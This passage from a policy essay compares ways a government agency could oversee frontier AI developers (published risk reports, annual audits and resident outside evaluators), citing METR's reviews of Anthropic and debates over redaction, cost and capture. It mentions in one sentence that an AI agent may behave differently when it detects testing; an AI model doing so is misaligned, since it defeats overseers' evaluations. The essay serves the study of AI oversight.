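The NRC also had about four decades of operating experience when it designed the process, and reactors don't change much from year to year. AI developers replace their models within months, and an agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An AI agency would therefore have to revise its indicators more often and rely on them less. But it would have far fewer organisations to watch, so it could more easily station people at each one.

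### Reports, audits and resident evaluators

The simplest alternative to this procedure is to require only reports, as California and New York mostly do. Reports take the overseer little work and expose few secrets, and a duty to publish them may push a company to examine its own risks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a slightly stronger version, with regular risk reports and a published review of them by at least one qualified outside evaluator.

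A weakness of reports is that the developer selects the evidence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Reviewing the report only partly solves this problem. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in February that the risk from automated research was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

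Annual audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, give an outsider access to the records without the expense of a permanent presence. They may suit slow-moving matters such as security procedures, but an audit in January would reveal little about an agent released in June. Auditors also need to be trained. Commenting on a proposal that relies on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government-run assessment could be faster, since there are only about five leading developers. The same proposal would have a federal centre test models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The institute points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staffing.

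A government overseer can lose its independence too. Staff at the Commerce Department's federal testing centre are reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This might speed up decisions, but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish findings the administration dislikes.

Evaluators who work inside the laboratories would see the most. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading developer give an outside team the same continuing access as its employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the team's members to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included such evaluators among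 five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

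The objections to this arrangement are cost, secrecy and capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the organisation it oversees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises cost and capture. Its most serious objection is that METR is not independent, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, and it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges adds that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges is polemical and attributes motives without proof, but the point about dismissal is sound.

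The staffing problem is easier to solve. The Hugging Face investigation used roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript. At that rate, reading 3,000 transcripts every quarter would cost about $3.6 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold in California's law. Routine screening should cost less than an investigation. Six people could supervise it, though they could hardly follow everything a company of thousands does.

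Secrecy has already limited what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers' work, which is a fair concern because competitors can read a public report. METR still had better terms than for its October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. By November, METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and describe what kind.

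Deeper access also led to a finding that Anthropic's rating did not convey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An overseer that had tied a response to that threshold would want to know this.

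*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) partly answers the fear of capture. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly to developers. Publishing also helps developers learn from one another. But it does less to address capture when developers redact more of the evidence.

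Cotra also argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. On this view, an agency that fixed its signals now might count the wrong things precisely, and evaluators would do better to investigate open questions. That is a good reason to choose few core signals and schedule frequent revisions. It is a weaker reason to delay choosing them, because an agency has to study past incidents to choose its signals, and that research would produce some of the evidence Cotra wants.

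An agency could combine all three proposals by using reports for routine figures, audits for procedures, and resident evaluators for random samples and unexpected problems. A law could give the evaluators a right of access that a developer could not withdraw. It could also let the agency choose and pay them, so that the agency could avoid evaluators with close ties to the developer. Such a law would also address Gyges's point about dismissal, which applies more to Anthropic's voluntary arrangement than to the legislation Amodei proposes. Congress may not pass such a law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.
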